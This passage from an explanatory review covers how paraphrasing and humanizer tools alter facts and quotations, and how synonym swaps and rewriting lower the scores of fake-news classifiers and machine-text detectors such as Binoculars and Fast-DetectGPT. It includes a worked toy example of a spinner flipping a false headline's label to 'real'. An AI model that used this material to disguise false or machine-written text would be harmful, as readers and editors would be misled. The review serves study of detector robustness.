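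Quotations had the highest rate of change, but only six of the 15 were statements by named people, all from two news articles. The other nine were four suggested lines for requesting a promotion, two placeholder achievements in a cover-letter template, two questions an author might ask and the term "discretionary time off". Rewording a suggested line does not make anything false. Without quotations, the share of documents with an alteration ranges from 11 to 58% across the tools, and ten of the 11 tools are still above 20%. The lowest tool's rate drops from 35% to 11%, so quotations accounted for most of its apparent errors.

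Two AI systems, and no people, tested the checker's accuracy. The AI assistant that wrote the checker listed the altered units in 40 pairs of texts without seeing the checker's output. All 33 of the checker's flags matched that list, and the checker found 35 of the 37 changes on it. An assistant is likely to agree with a program it wrote, so the researchers had a different AI system audit 20 pairs. That system accepted 26 of 31 flags, a precision of 84%, and its audit gave a recall of 93%. Two of the five flags it rejected were exact unit conversions, which the rules deliberately count as changes.

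The checker also misses errors. It checks for values and names but not how they relate, so if a report said that Hale had beaten Reyes and the rewrite swapped the names, it would find both and pass the text. In one real case, a rewrite changed advice to rest "2–3 days before the event" to "take it easy the day before", and the checker marked the 2 as kept because "a second ride" appeared elsewhere in the rewrite. It also ignores lost words such as "nearly". The figures therefore measure how often certain details survive, and the true share of rewrites with a factual error could be higher or lower.

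Wang and colleagues ran the same checker on a free humanizer model instructed to keep every fact, number, name and quotation unchanged. On machine-styled versions of US government texts, none of the model's four released versions altered more than 2.8% of numbers or 1.1% of names. These rates look much better than those of the commercial tools, but the texts were different, so the comparison is loose. Despite the instruction, the model reworded 67 to 78% of quotations, most of which were real statements by named people.

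### Do the tools that fool detectors change more facts?

Wang and colleagues did not find clear evidence that tools that evade detection better also lose more content, although a tool that rewrites more heavily has more chances both to hide the machine's style and to lose a detail. They ranked the 11 commercial tools by the share of units they kept and by how human seven commercial detectors judged their output. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, was −0.46. Tools that evaded detection better tended to keep less, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.65 to 0.08, which includes no relationship. Before the analysis, they had decided to accept a trade-off only if the correlation was −0.5 or lower and the interval excluded zero, and the result met neither condition.

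Eleven tools are too few to rule out a moderate trade-off between evasion and accuracy. The two tools that detectors caught most often still altered something in 55% and 45% of documents, so poor evasion does not guarantee accuracy. Pangram, the detector company, says that more fluent humanizers are easier for its product to detect, but this does not show whether they keep the facts.

### Why a similarity score misses a changed fact

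The leaderboard does try to measure whether meaning survives, using embedding similarity. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and its developers train it so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual score for two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

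A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Each vector combines a text's topic, vocabulary, style and facts, so a single digit in a 500-word article contributes very little to it.

*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) compared two language-model rewrites of each of 8,327 short texts. One was a near-copy with one fact changed, such as "magnesium" to "beryllium" in a sentence about a metal surface, and the other was a reworded version meant to keep every fact. A small embedding model gave the altered copies an average similarity to the original of 0.992, compared with 0.827 for the faithful rewrites, and scored the altered copy higher in 99.58% of cases. On these averages, a publisher who accepted only rewrites scoring above 0.9 would accept the altered copies and reject the faithful rewrites.

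The faithful rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which lowered their scores. The gap in scores was smaller for the shortest rewrites but did not disappear. Adeola tested one model on machine-written data that nobody had checked by hand. Extra training on examples of this kind raised the model's share of correct choices from 0.42% to only 29.37%.

Other researchers have found the same weakness in larger models. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the figure, such as 20% or 5%. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This task is harder than comparing a text with its rewrite, because it requires knowing that 20 is more than 15. Embedding models can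 also miss negation, which requires no arithmetic. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), three of them scored the similarity of "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" at 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96, with the highest score coming from the model adapted for medicine.

Comparing individual claims with the source works better. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) tested two models on reports with deliberately inserted errors: an entailment model, which estimates whether one statement follows from another, and a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to set answers. The models separated sentences with factual errors from correct ones with AUROCs of 0.961 and 0.968, though news may be harder than medical reports. The method also depends on having the right source. *MedFabric* (2026) gives examples of medical statements that still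 read well after one word is changed, such as "with" to "without". A checker can catch such a change only by consulting the passage the statement came from.

### When rewriting makes a true report false

Researchers often describe rewriting as changing a text's wording but not its content. Bao and colleagues, for instance, treat a text as a combination of content and expression, and say that attacks on detectors change the expression while "largely" preserving the content. That may be good enough for a marketing email, but one wrong figure in a news report can make its main claim false.

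Quotations are the clearest danger, because newspaper readers take quotation marks to mean that the person said those words. Suppose the mayor of Westerby says "we did not expect cracks this deep", and a humanizer returns "we had no idea the bridge was so dangerous", still in quotation marks. The article would then report an admission the mayor never made. Real tools do reword statements like this. The best of the 11 commercial humanizers kept only four of the 15 quoted passages in the leaderboard texts, so every tool must have reworded or dropped at least two of the six statements by named people. Three tools kept none of them. All six statements came from two articles, so they are very little evidence about news in general.

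Small error rates also add up over a long article. The most accurate version of the free humanizer altered about 1% of the numbers and names in the government texts. Each passage contained about seven such details, and 6% of the passages had at least one altered. If the same rate applied to news articles with 30 numbers and names each, and the errors were independent, about one in four rewritten articles would contain an altered detail.

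Paraphrased articles cause the same labelling problem as spun ones in tests of fake-news classifiers, because a rewrite still labelled "real" may now be false. Filtering by embedding similarity will not reliably remove the false rewrites and may remove accurate ones instead. Researchers can check each claim against the original article, but an editor who receives only the rewrite has to check its facts against other reporting.

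## What rewriting does to the features that detectors read

A fake-news classifier or machine-text detector turns a text into numbers called features, such as how often the word "bridge" occurs or the average sentence length, and calculates a label or score from them. Rewriting can change the result only by changing these numbers. Synonym swaps and full paraphrases change different features, and sometimes one raises a feature that the other lowers.

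### Word counts and a toy fake-news classifier

The simplest features are word counts. A classifier has a vocabulary, the list of words that occurred in its training articles, and counts each of them in a new article. Raw counts give most weight to words like "the", so many classifiers use TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) instead. It multiplies a word's frequency in one article by a measure of its rarity in the whole collection:

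tf-idf(w, d) = (n(w, d) / n(d)) × ln(N / df(w))

Here n(w, d) is the number of times word w occurs in article d, n(d) is the article's length in words, N is the number of articles in the collection, and df(w) is the number that contain w. Suppose "bridge" occurs five times in a 400-word article and in 200 of 10,000 training articles. Its value is 0.0125 × ln 50 = 0.049. A word that occurs in every article gets zero, because ln 1 = 0.

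A spinner that changes every "bridge" to "viaduct" reduces the TF-IDF value for "bridge" to zero. If four training articles contain "viaduct", its value becomes 0.0125 × ln 2,500 = 0.098, twice the value "bridge" had, although the classifier's weight for "viaduct" is based on only those four articles. If no training article contains "viaduct", the classifier ignores it. *SGG* also uses TF-IDF for pairs of neighbouring words, and one swap in the middle of a sentence changes two pairs.

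A toy classifier shows how such changes can flip a label. All the numbers in this example are invented. A word's weight is positive if it points to fake news and negative if it points to real news. The score is a constant plus the weights of the words present, and a score above zero means "fake":

score = b + Σ weight(w)

The blogger who invented the Westerby bridge story headlines it "Shocking report exposes cracks hidden in doomed bridge". The weights are 1.4 for "shocking", 0.9 for "exposes", 0.8 for "doomed", 0.4 for "hidden", 0.1 for "cracks", 0 for "in", −0.2 for "bridge" and −0.5 for "report". They add up to 2.9, and the constant b is −1.0, so the headline scores 1.9. A spinner then swaps three words.

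| Headline | Change in weight | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking report exposes cracks hidden in doomed bridge | – | 1.9 | Fake |
| Startling report exposes cracks hidden in doomed bridge | 1.4 to 0.3 | 0.8 | Fake |
| Startling report reveals cracks hidden in doomed bridge | 0.9 to 0.2 | 0.1 | Fake |
| Startling report reveals cracks hidden in luckless bridge | 0.8 to 0 | −0.7 | Real |

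"Luckless" never occurred in the training articles, so it has no weight. Losing "doomed" was enough to flip the label from fake to real, even though the story is still false and the new headline has no stronger signs of real news than the old one.

Spinning could also flip a true article's label from real to fake. In the news collection that Verma examined, "said" was a mark of real articles, so a spinner that changes it to "stated" removes evidence that the article is real. The toy example also makes flipping a label look easy, because its three swaps replace the three words with the largest weights. A spinner doesn't use the weights to choose words, so many of its swaps should have little effect, and some should cancel out.

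Paraphrasing changes more of the words, and some of its changes follow a pattern. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from language-technology papers published in 2022, with requests that colleagues and students said they often used. The revised passages had longer and more complex words. They also compared 37,760 papers from before and after ChatGPT became available. Formal words such as "utilize", "comprehensive" and "subsequently" became more common, while plainer ones such as "use", "good" and "then" became less common. Topics also changed over the same period, but the revised passages support the researchers' view that language models caused part of the shift.

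*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares revisions of the same essays by people and by language models. The models replaced much more vocabulary than people did. Revisions by one Claude model had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.476 from the first draft; this measure is zero when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and grows as their vocabularies differ more. A paraphraser could therefore add the same new words to every article it rewrites, whether true or false. If a classifier happens to weight those words toward "real", all the articles will look more real.

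### Vocabulary, grammar words and readability

Stylistic features describe how a text is written, whatever its subject. The table lists several for the Westerby sentence, its spun version ("The council decided on Monday to shut the Tarn Street crossing…") and its paraphrase ("Tarn Street bridge will close for eleven weeks after a council vote…"). A real detector would calculate them over a whole article, because one sentence is too short to give stable values.

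| Feature | Original | Spun | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| Different words ÷ all words | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Function words | 7 (35%) | 7 (35%) | 9 (41%) |
| Uses of "the" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Commas | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reading ease | 63.9 | 55.4 | 69.1 |

The type–token ratio, a common measure of vocabulary variety, is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer, because words start to repeat. A spinner can raise it by replacing a repeated word with several different synonyms. If a 100-word passage has 65 different words and uses "bridge" four times, changing these to "crossing", "span", "viaduct" and "overpass" raises the ratio from 0.65 to 0.68. A spinner that replaced "bridge" with the same word each time would leave the ratio unchanged.

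Paraphrasers affect the variety of vocabulary differently. In *Can You Detect the Difference?*, Tarım and Onan (2025) had two models rephrase 500 research abstracts. LLaMA writes one token after another, like most language models. LLaDA is a diffusion model that starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes. The average type–token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) was 0.770 for the originals, 0.745 for LLaMA's versions and 0.834 for LLaDA's. The test limited both models to 128 tokens per rewrite, which would cut many abstracts short and raise the ratio, so LLaDA's higher figure may not mean a richer vocabulary. Miletić and Falk found that passages improved by GPT-3.5, like LLaMA's versions, had less varied vocabulary.

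Detectors can also count rare words. *SGG* uses the writing checker Grammarly, which treats a word as rare if it is not among the 5,000 most common English words. Synonym swaps will often raise this count because they tend to replace common words with less common ones.

Function words are grammatical words such as "the", "of", "to" and "while". They appear in articles on any subject, so they reveal little about the topic but can help identify the author. Schuster and colleagues recount that as early as 1963, Mosteller and Wallace used word counts to work out who had written historical documents. A synonym spinner leaves most function words alone. In the Westerby sentence, it replaced "while" with "as", another function word, so the total stayed at seven. The paraphraser restructured the sentence, dropping both uses of "the" and adding "will", "after", "a", "so", "that" and "can".

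Replacing single words leaves punctuation and sentence length nearly unchanged, while a paraphraser can split or merge sentences. A program can measure variation in sentence length by dividing the standard deviation of the lengths by their mean. Sentences of 8, 20 and 32 words give 0.49, and rewriting them to 18, 20 and 22 words lowers the result to 0.08 without changing the average length. In Tarım and Onan's test, the average variation fell from 0.334 in the original abstracts to 0.244 with LLaMA and 0.251 with LLaDA. They call this measure "burstiness", a word that other researchers use for variation in perplexity from sentence to sentence.

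Readability formulas combine the length of words with the length of sentences. A common one is the Flesch reading-ease score, in which higher means easier:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

The Westerby sentence has 29 syllables in 20 words. The spun version has 31, because "decided" and "crossing" each have one more syllable than the words they replaced, and this lowers its score by 8.5 points. Changing only "bridge" to "viaduct" would lower the score by the same amount. Over a whole article, the effect depends on whether the replacements tend to have more syllables than the original words.

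Longer words lower the reading-ease score even when people find the text easier to read. The 20 experts in Miletić and Falk's pilot study generally rated the GPT-3.5 versions as more understandable than the originals, despite their longer words. The score helps a classifier only if it differed between real and fake news in the training examples. In a sample pair that *SGG* prints, the real article scored 58 and the fake one 72, and the real one also had longer and rarer words, but one pair is far too little to show that the pattern is general. If a classifier learned this pattern, a paraphraser that added formal words would make false articles look more real.

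### Emotive words and word vectors

Many fake-news classifiers measure the emotional tone of an article. A simple program looks up each word in a sentiment dictionary and averages the scores. The one in *SGG* scores polarity from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) and subjectivity from 0 (factual) to 1 (opinion).

Suppose a dictionary gives "shocking" an invented score of −0.9, "doomed" −0.7 and "startling" −0.2, and has no entry for any other word in either version of the blogger's headline. The original headline averages −0.8. The spun one averages −0.2, because "luckless" is missing from the dictionary and only "startling" is counted. The spun headline therefore gets a milder score, though a reader would still find it alarming.

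A full paraphrase can change the tone of whole sentences, and the direction of the change depends on the model and the user's instructions. Miletić and Falk cite earlier studies that found more positive sentiment in text written entirely by models. A paraphraser may also make text more positive, but it has to work from an existing article, which limits how positive a report about a damaged bridge can become.

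Word embeddings reduce the effect of synonym swaps. They give each word its own vector, and words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. A classifier can average the vectors of an article's n words:

v(d) = (1 / n) × (v(w₁) + v(w₂) + … + v(wₙ))

Replacing one word in an n-word article changes the average of its word vectors by 1/n of the difference between the two words' vectors. "Bridge" and "crossing" probably have fairly similar vectors, so replacing one with the other in a 400-word article hardly changes the average. The classifier in the toy example treated "doomed" and "luckless" as unrelated, but one that used word vectors could treat them as similar if its list had a vector for "luckless". The average also ignores word order, so moving a clause to the start of a sentence doesn't affect it.

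*SGG* uses a related method. It sorts the vectors of all the words in its collection into clusters, then counts how many of an article's words fall into each cluster. A good synonym will often land in the same cluster as the original and leave the counts unchanged, but a wrong one may land in a different cluster. For example, "near" has a single vector that mixes all its uses, and that vector is probably some way from the one for "shut".

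Models such as BERT and RoBERTa produce contextual embeddings, which give a word a different vector each time it occurs, depending on the words around it. "Close" in "close the bridge" gets a different vector from "close" in "close to the bridge". Changing "close the bridge" to "near the bridge" also changes the vectors of the neighbouring words. A suitable synonym should change them much less. Developers who train a classifier on top of such a model usually adjust the whole model, so they can't use a formula to work out which words or patterns will affect the label. They have to test the effect of rewriting.

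### How probability-based detectors score a text

Many machine-text detectors use the probability that a language model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), the word after "President" is "Joe" with probability 0.37, "Biden" with 0.24 and "Donald" with 0.11. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is 0.99 for "Joe" and 2.21 for "Donald". *Stumbling Blocks* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes detectors that instead average the tokens' ranks in the model's list of candidates, or the logarithms of those ranks. Both kinds of detector treat text consisting mostly of likely, high-ranking tokens as machine-like.

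Perplexity turns the average surprisal of a text of N tokens into a single number:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1 / N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

In an invented example, a model gives the four words "to close the bridge" probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. A spinner then replaces "close", and for simplicity the probabilities of the other three words stay the same.

| Wording | Probability of the second word | Perplexity |
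|---|---|---|
| to close the bridge | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| to shut the bridge | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| to near the bridge | 0.0002 | 17.8 |

The odd synonym is a thousand times less likely than the original word and makes the perplexity more than five times as high. In a longer text, each word affects perplexity less. The same swap would raise the perplexity of a 100-token text by only about 7%, so a spinner has to change many words to have a large effect.

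Perplexity alone is a poor test of authorship because some subjects are surprising. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a paragraph that GPT-4 wrote about a capybara astrophysicist. Few texts combine those two words, so the paragraph had a higher perplexity than the average human text. A detector based on perplexity, without access to the prompt, would classify it as human writing.

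Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by using two closely related language models, here A and B. It divides the log of the text's perplexity by the log of its cross-perplexity:

score = ln PPL_A(x) / ln XPPL_A,B(x)

ln XPPL_A,B(x) = −(1 / N) × Σᵢ Σᵥ p_A(v | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) × ln p_B(v | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

The second formula takes every position i in the text and every token v that could come next, and gives the average surprisal, according to B, of the tokens that A would predict. The denominator is therefore high where the next word is hard for any model to guess, as in a story about a capybara astrophysicist. Text that scores below 0.901 counts as machine-written, and the capybara paragraph scored 0.73. Shportko and Verbitsky (2025), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, found a median score of about 1.0 for human text.

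An odd synonym raises a text's log-perplexity directly, but it changes the log-cross-perplexity only through the positions that follow, because the prediction at each position depends only on earlier words. Suppose a 20-token machine text has a log-perplexity of 2.0 and a log-cross-perplexity of 2.5, which gives a ratio of 0.80. Replacing one token with another a thousand times less likely adds ln 1,000 / 20 = 0.35 to the log-perplexity. Ignoring the effect on later positions, the score rises to 0.94, which counts as human. In a 200-token text, the same swap would raise the score only to 0.81.

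DetectGPT compares a text with slightly altered versions of itself. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, reasoned that a model's output is near a local peak of probability, so most small changes will make it less likely. A person's wording has no special place in the model's probabilities, and a small change may make it more likely or less. DetectGPT blanks out about 15% of the words, has another model fill the gaps, and repeats this up to about 100 times. It then calculates

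d(x) = ln p(x) − average of ln p(x̃)

where x̃ stands for the altered versions. A large positive value suggests machine writing. Mitchell and colleagues also divide it by the standard deviation of the altered versions' log-probabilities, which improved detection slightly. If a spinner has already moved a machine text away from its peak, further changes should lower its probability less, and some may even raise it by replacing a clumsy synonym with a natural word.

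Scoring 100 altered texts takes a lot of computing. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, keep the passage fixed and consider what else could have filled each position. This was 340 times faster in their test. Their score is

d(x) = (ln p(x) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability that the passage would have if the model picked every token at random according to its probabilities. Machine texts typically scored about 3 and human texts about 0.

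An invented example gives similar numbers. At each of 20 positions, a model offers three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The mean μ is −16.0 and the standard deviation σ is 3.1.

| Choice of tokens | ln p(x) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The likeliest token 20 times | −7.1 | 2.8 |
| The three tokens 14, 4 and 2 times, matching their probabilities | −16.0 | 0.0 |
| The likeliest token 16 times, the least likely 4 times | −14.9 | 0.4 |

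The last row could represent the first text after a spinner has changed one word in five. Its score has dropped nearly to the level of the human texts. A real spinner may choose words with probabilities far below one in ten, which could push the score below zero.

The numerator of the Fast-DetectGPT formula combines two older measures, the probability of the text and entropy, which is how uncertain the model is about each next token. In tests where the detector could use the model that wrote the text, probability alone gave an average AUROC of 0.87, entropy alone gave 0.50, the same as guessing, and Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.99. Entropy becomes useful as a baseline for judging whether the token actually chosen was unusually probable.

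The order of likely and unlikely tokens may also help detectors. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) sorts tokens into levels of surprisal and counts how often each level follows another. In model text, a highly predictable token often comes straight after a very surprising one. Spinning might weaken this pattern, because an odd synonym can make the words after it harder to predict.

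Researchers still use Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT for comparison, but with newer models. *SPADE* (2026) runs both with three pairs of models, from the Falcon, LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen3 families. Different pairs give different probabilities, so a threshold set for one pair, such as 0.901, may not work for another.

### Why rewriting can move a score either way

Swapping in synonyms generally makes a text look less machine-written, because a clumsy synonym is a word that few language models would predict at that point. Paraphrasing can have the opposite effect, because paraphrasers tend to produce predictable words, which can leave machine-like patterns even in human-written text.

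Shill and Nandi measured the effect of synonym swaps that replaced a median of 21% of the words in each document. They used a benchmark's automatic substitutions, not the output of a commercial spinner. The table gives the average change in score, divided by the original gap between the average human and machine scores. A value of −1 means the average machine score moved to the original human average.

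| Detector | Machine text | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT (with GPT-Neo) | −1.01 | −0.68 |
| Average log-probability | −0.93 | −0.77 |
| Binoculars | −0.74 | −0.30 |
| RoBERTa (trained classifier) | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| RADAR (trained classifier) | −0.09 | +0.01 |

Rewriting moved both human and machine text towards "human" on the three probability-based detectors, and it moved machine text further. Shill and Nandi attribute this to machine text consisting of high-probability words, so that replacing them lowers its probability more. This fits the detectors' formulas well. The two trained classifiers' scores hardly changed. Shill and Nandi suggest that these classifiers rely on word choice and style, which synonyms leave intact. But swapping in a synonym does change word choice, and the scores can't show which features a trained model uses. Other trained detectors may also be less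 stable. Schuster and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bakhtin and colleagues in which random changes to a text made a trained detector rate it as more human.

Tarım and Onan's abstracts show the opposite effect. The human originals had an average GPT-2 perplexity of 43.0, and LLaMA's rephrased versions had 18.4. A detector that relied on low perplexity would be much more likely to flag the rewrites, even though people had written the originals. The test probably exaggerates the drop, because the researchers set LLaMA to pick the most likely token every time, while many tools allow some variation.

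The abstracts that LLaDA rephrased had an average perplexity of 44.6, almost the same as the originals. Tarım and Onan conclude that diffusion models write text that resembles human writing in its perplexity. But the rephrased abstracts may have looked human mainly because LLaDA had kept more of the human text. They shared more wording with their sources than LLaMA's did. In the same paper, when LLaDA wrote abstracts from titles alone, their average perplexity was 17.3, even lower than LLaMA's 25.3.

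Shill and Nandi also found that paraphrasing can make text look either more or less machine-like to detectors. After one paraphraser rewrote human documents, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20% of them and Binoculars 14%, at thresholds that flagged about 1% of the originals. A detector that used average log-probability flagged none. In a smaller test on 100 human and 100 machine documents, paraphrasing lowered the average Fast-DetectGPT score of machine text from 4.56 to −0.50 and that of human text from −0.24 to −1.68. Both kinds of text therefore looked less machine-like in this test, contrary to the paper's general statement that paraphrasing makes text look more machine-like.

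These results make sense if each paraphraser moves every text towards the level of predictability typical of the paraphraser's own output, as measured by the detector's model. A very predictable machine text would then become less predictable, and an unusual human text may become more predictable. This is an inference from a few experiments, but it explains why a humanizer can help hide a chatbot's essay but also get a student's own essay flagged.

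### What stays in the text

A synonym spinner leaves sentence order, punctuation and most function words in place. It usually keeps names and numbers too, though it sometimes changes a name, as in "Rich Baskin". Shill and Nandi compared rewritten documents with their sources in runs of three characters, and similarity was 0.69 for documents with swapped synonyms and 0.50 for paraphrased ones. Similarity of meaning, measured with an embedding model, was 0.92 for the synonym swaps and 0.87 for the paraphrases. Paraphrasing therefore changed the spelling and order of the text much more than its general meaning.

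Paraphrasing also leaves most names and numbers unchanged, though not reliably, as the count of altered details in commercial humanizers' output showed. Words closely tied to the subject often stay because they have no good substitute. The paraphrase of the Westerby sentence kept "council", "bridge", "workers" and "arches". Whether sentences stay in order depends on the tool. Wang and colleagues tested one paraphraser that preserves the order because it rewrites each sentence separately, and another that can reorder, split and merge sentences across a passage.

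Stylistic features are harder to classify, because a paraphraser changes nearly all of them at least a little. Shportko and Verbitsky trained a detector on five: word length, vocabulary variety, punctuation, variation in sentence length and the share of very common words. After a commercial humanizer rewrote the machine texts, the detector's F1 fell by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for Binoculars. The test used 201 rewritten texts, and the style detector was the weaker of the two before rewriting. Its F1 may have fallen less partly because the humanizer replaced the original model's machine-like patterns with its own.

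Models can also learn stylistic features from many authors' writing instead of relying on a fixed list. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, found that these learned features persist through many kinds of rewriting. *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (2024) reports that they became less useful as the share of paraphrased documents grew. The two findings are compatible, since a stylistic trace can weaken without disappearing. The trace is easier to find in several documents from one source than in a single article, which is often all an editor has.

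## How far fake-news classification falls after rewriting

In published tests, plain paraphrasing usually lowers a fake-news classifier's score by a few points. Restyling, or rewriting an article in the tone of a given kind of outlet while keeping its claims, can push the score below chance. A classifier can fail by passing a false article or flagging a true one, so it matters which kind the researchers rewrote. Most rewrote both and published only a combined score.

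### Plain paraphrasing

In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Das and Dodge (2025) tested 17 classifiers, from decision trees based on word counts to fine-tuned language models. They used two datasets, a collection of 5,524 real and 5,030 fake texts about COVID-19 and the LIAR set of short PolitiFact statements, with all six of its labels from "true" to "pants-fire". GPT, Llama and Pegasus, an older and smaller model, paraphrased both real and fake texts. The table gives F1 scores on the COVID-19 texts for five of the classifiers.

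| Classifier | Original | GPT | Llama | Pegasus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.939 | 0.918 | 0.927 | 0.879 |
| BERT | 0.930 | 0.922 | 0.902 | 0.877 |
| Logistic regression, word counts | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.893 | 0.866 |
| Logistic regression, word vectors | 0.868 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.837 |
| Decision tree, word counts | 0.855 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.804 |
| Average loss, all 17 | – | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.052 |

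Every classifier did worse on every kind of paraphrase, but the largest drop was only 0.068. On Pegasus paraphrases, logistic regression's score fell less with word vectors than with word counts, as one would expect if synonyms have similar vectors. The word-vector version still scored lower after paraphrasing because it had started lower.

The scores average over both classes, so they don't show how many fakes passed as real, though the paper presents the results as a failure to detect fake news. On the Pegasus versions, the averaged precision and recall stayed within 0.003 of each other, which would be unlikely if the classifiers had started labeling most texts real or most texts fake.

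Das and Dodge write that they measured "the same set of detectors" on both versions, but they do not say whether they retrained the classifiers on the rewritten texts. They may have tested 17 trained models twice, in which case the losses show how unfamiliar wording affects an existing filter. Or they may have trained 17 kinds of model afresh on each version, in which case the losses show that paraphrasing removed some useful signals altogether, and a filter trained only on the originals might do worse than the table suggests. The balanced errors fit retraining slightly better, because a fixed classifier often assigns one label too often when its input changes, but this evidence isn't conclusive.

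On LIAR, accuracy had little room to fall. No classifier got more than 27.7% of statements right on any version, and always answering "half true", the most common label, would be right about 21% of the time. Paraphrasing with GPT raised accuracy for 11 of the 17 classifiers and lowered it for six, while paraphrasing with Pegasus raised it for four and lowered it for 13.

Some of the paper's F1 scores on LIAR rise more than the accuracy scores, partly because of how the researchers averaged across labels. For example, one classifier's F1 rises from 0.165 to 0.232 with GPT's paraphrases, while its accuracy rises only from 0.214 to 0.248. For the 12 simpler classifiers, recall equals accuracy on the rewritten statements but not on the originals. Recall equals accuracy when the average weights each label by its number of statements, so the researchers probably used an unweighted average for the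 originals.

Das and Dodge suggest that changes in sentiment explain some of the errors. They applied LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributed to a classifier's decision, to a fake COVID-19 text that BERT had labelled correctly. Words such as "hoax" and "misinformation" had contributed to the fake label. Llama's paraphrase contained more positive phrases, such as "essential tip", and BERT labelled it real. A sentiment program's negative score fell from 0.58 for the original to 0.08 for the paraphrase, and its positive score rose from 0.01 to 0.21.

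To see how common such shifts were, they subtracted each text's negative score from its positive score before and after rewriting, and compared the two results. For GPT's paraphrases of the COVID-19 texts, the difference changed by more than 0.5 in 6.86% of cases and by more than 1, which guarantees a change from negative to positive or the reverse, in 0.45%. But they did not check whether these were the texts the classifiers got wrong, and they say the explanation needs a fuller study.

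Loss of meaning could also explain part of the result. Of the three paraphrasers, GPT scored highest on an automatic measure of similarity to the original COVID-19 texts and Pegasus lowest, with averages 1.78 standard deviations apart. GPT also hurt the classifiers least and Pegasus most. Some of the classifiers' apparent errors on Pegasus's paraphrases may come from texts whose claims had changed while their labels stayed the same.

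### Restyling as CNN or a tabloid

The best-known test of restyling, *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2024), dates from 2023. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to rewrite fake news articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. The articles came from three collections, each half real and half fake: 450 political articles from PolitiFact, 7,916 celebrity stories from GossipCop, and 7,500 articles from LUN, whose fake half consists of satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The researchers trained ten classifiers on 80% of each collection and tested them on restyled versions of the other 20%. They also tested three general-purpose language models zero-shot, meaning that the models labelled articles "real" or "fake" without training on examples.

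The table gives the fall in F1, averaged over the two classes. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Classifier | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| dEFEND (recurrent network) | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| SAFE (convolutional network) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| SentGCN (graph of sentences) | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| DualEmo (BERT with emotion features) | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
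| RoBERTa | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| DeBERTa | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| UDA (BERT trained on reworded copies) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| PET (trained with fill-in-the-blank questions) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| KPT (similar to PET) | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA2-13B, zero-shot | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The often-quoted "38%" refers to LLaMA2's F1 on LUN, which fell from 0.710 to 0.326, a drop of 38 points on a 100-point scale and more than half of the original score. RoBERTa started higher but fell from 0.821 to 0.525 on LUN, which is close to guessing. On GossipCop, none of the ten trained classifiers lost more than 0.06. Wu and colleagues attribute the large losses on LUN to the strong house styles of satire, hoaxes and propaganda, which make a classifier more likely to rely on style.

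These losses were measured on the assumption that restyling did not change whether each article was true. The researchers checked this by having GPT-3.5 extract the main claim from one version of an article and judge whether the other version supported it, which it did in 86 to 89% of cases. The check covered rewrites in an objective tone, but tabloid versions seem more likely to exaggerate. Objective rewrites can also weaken a claim. In one example printed in the paper, GPT-3.5 rewrote a gossip item about a politician's daughter and inserted "allegedly" before one of the accusations.

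### Zero-shot models in 2026

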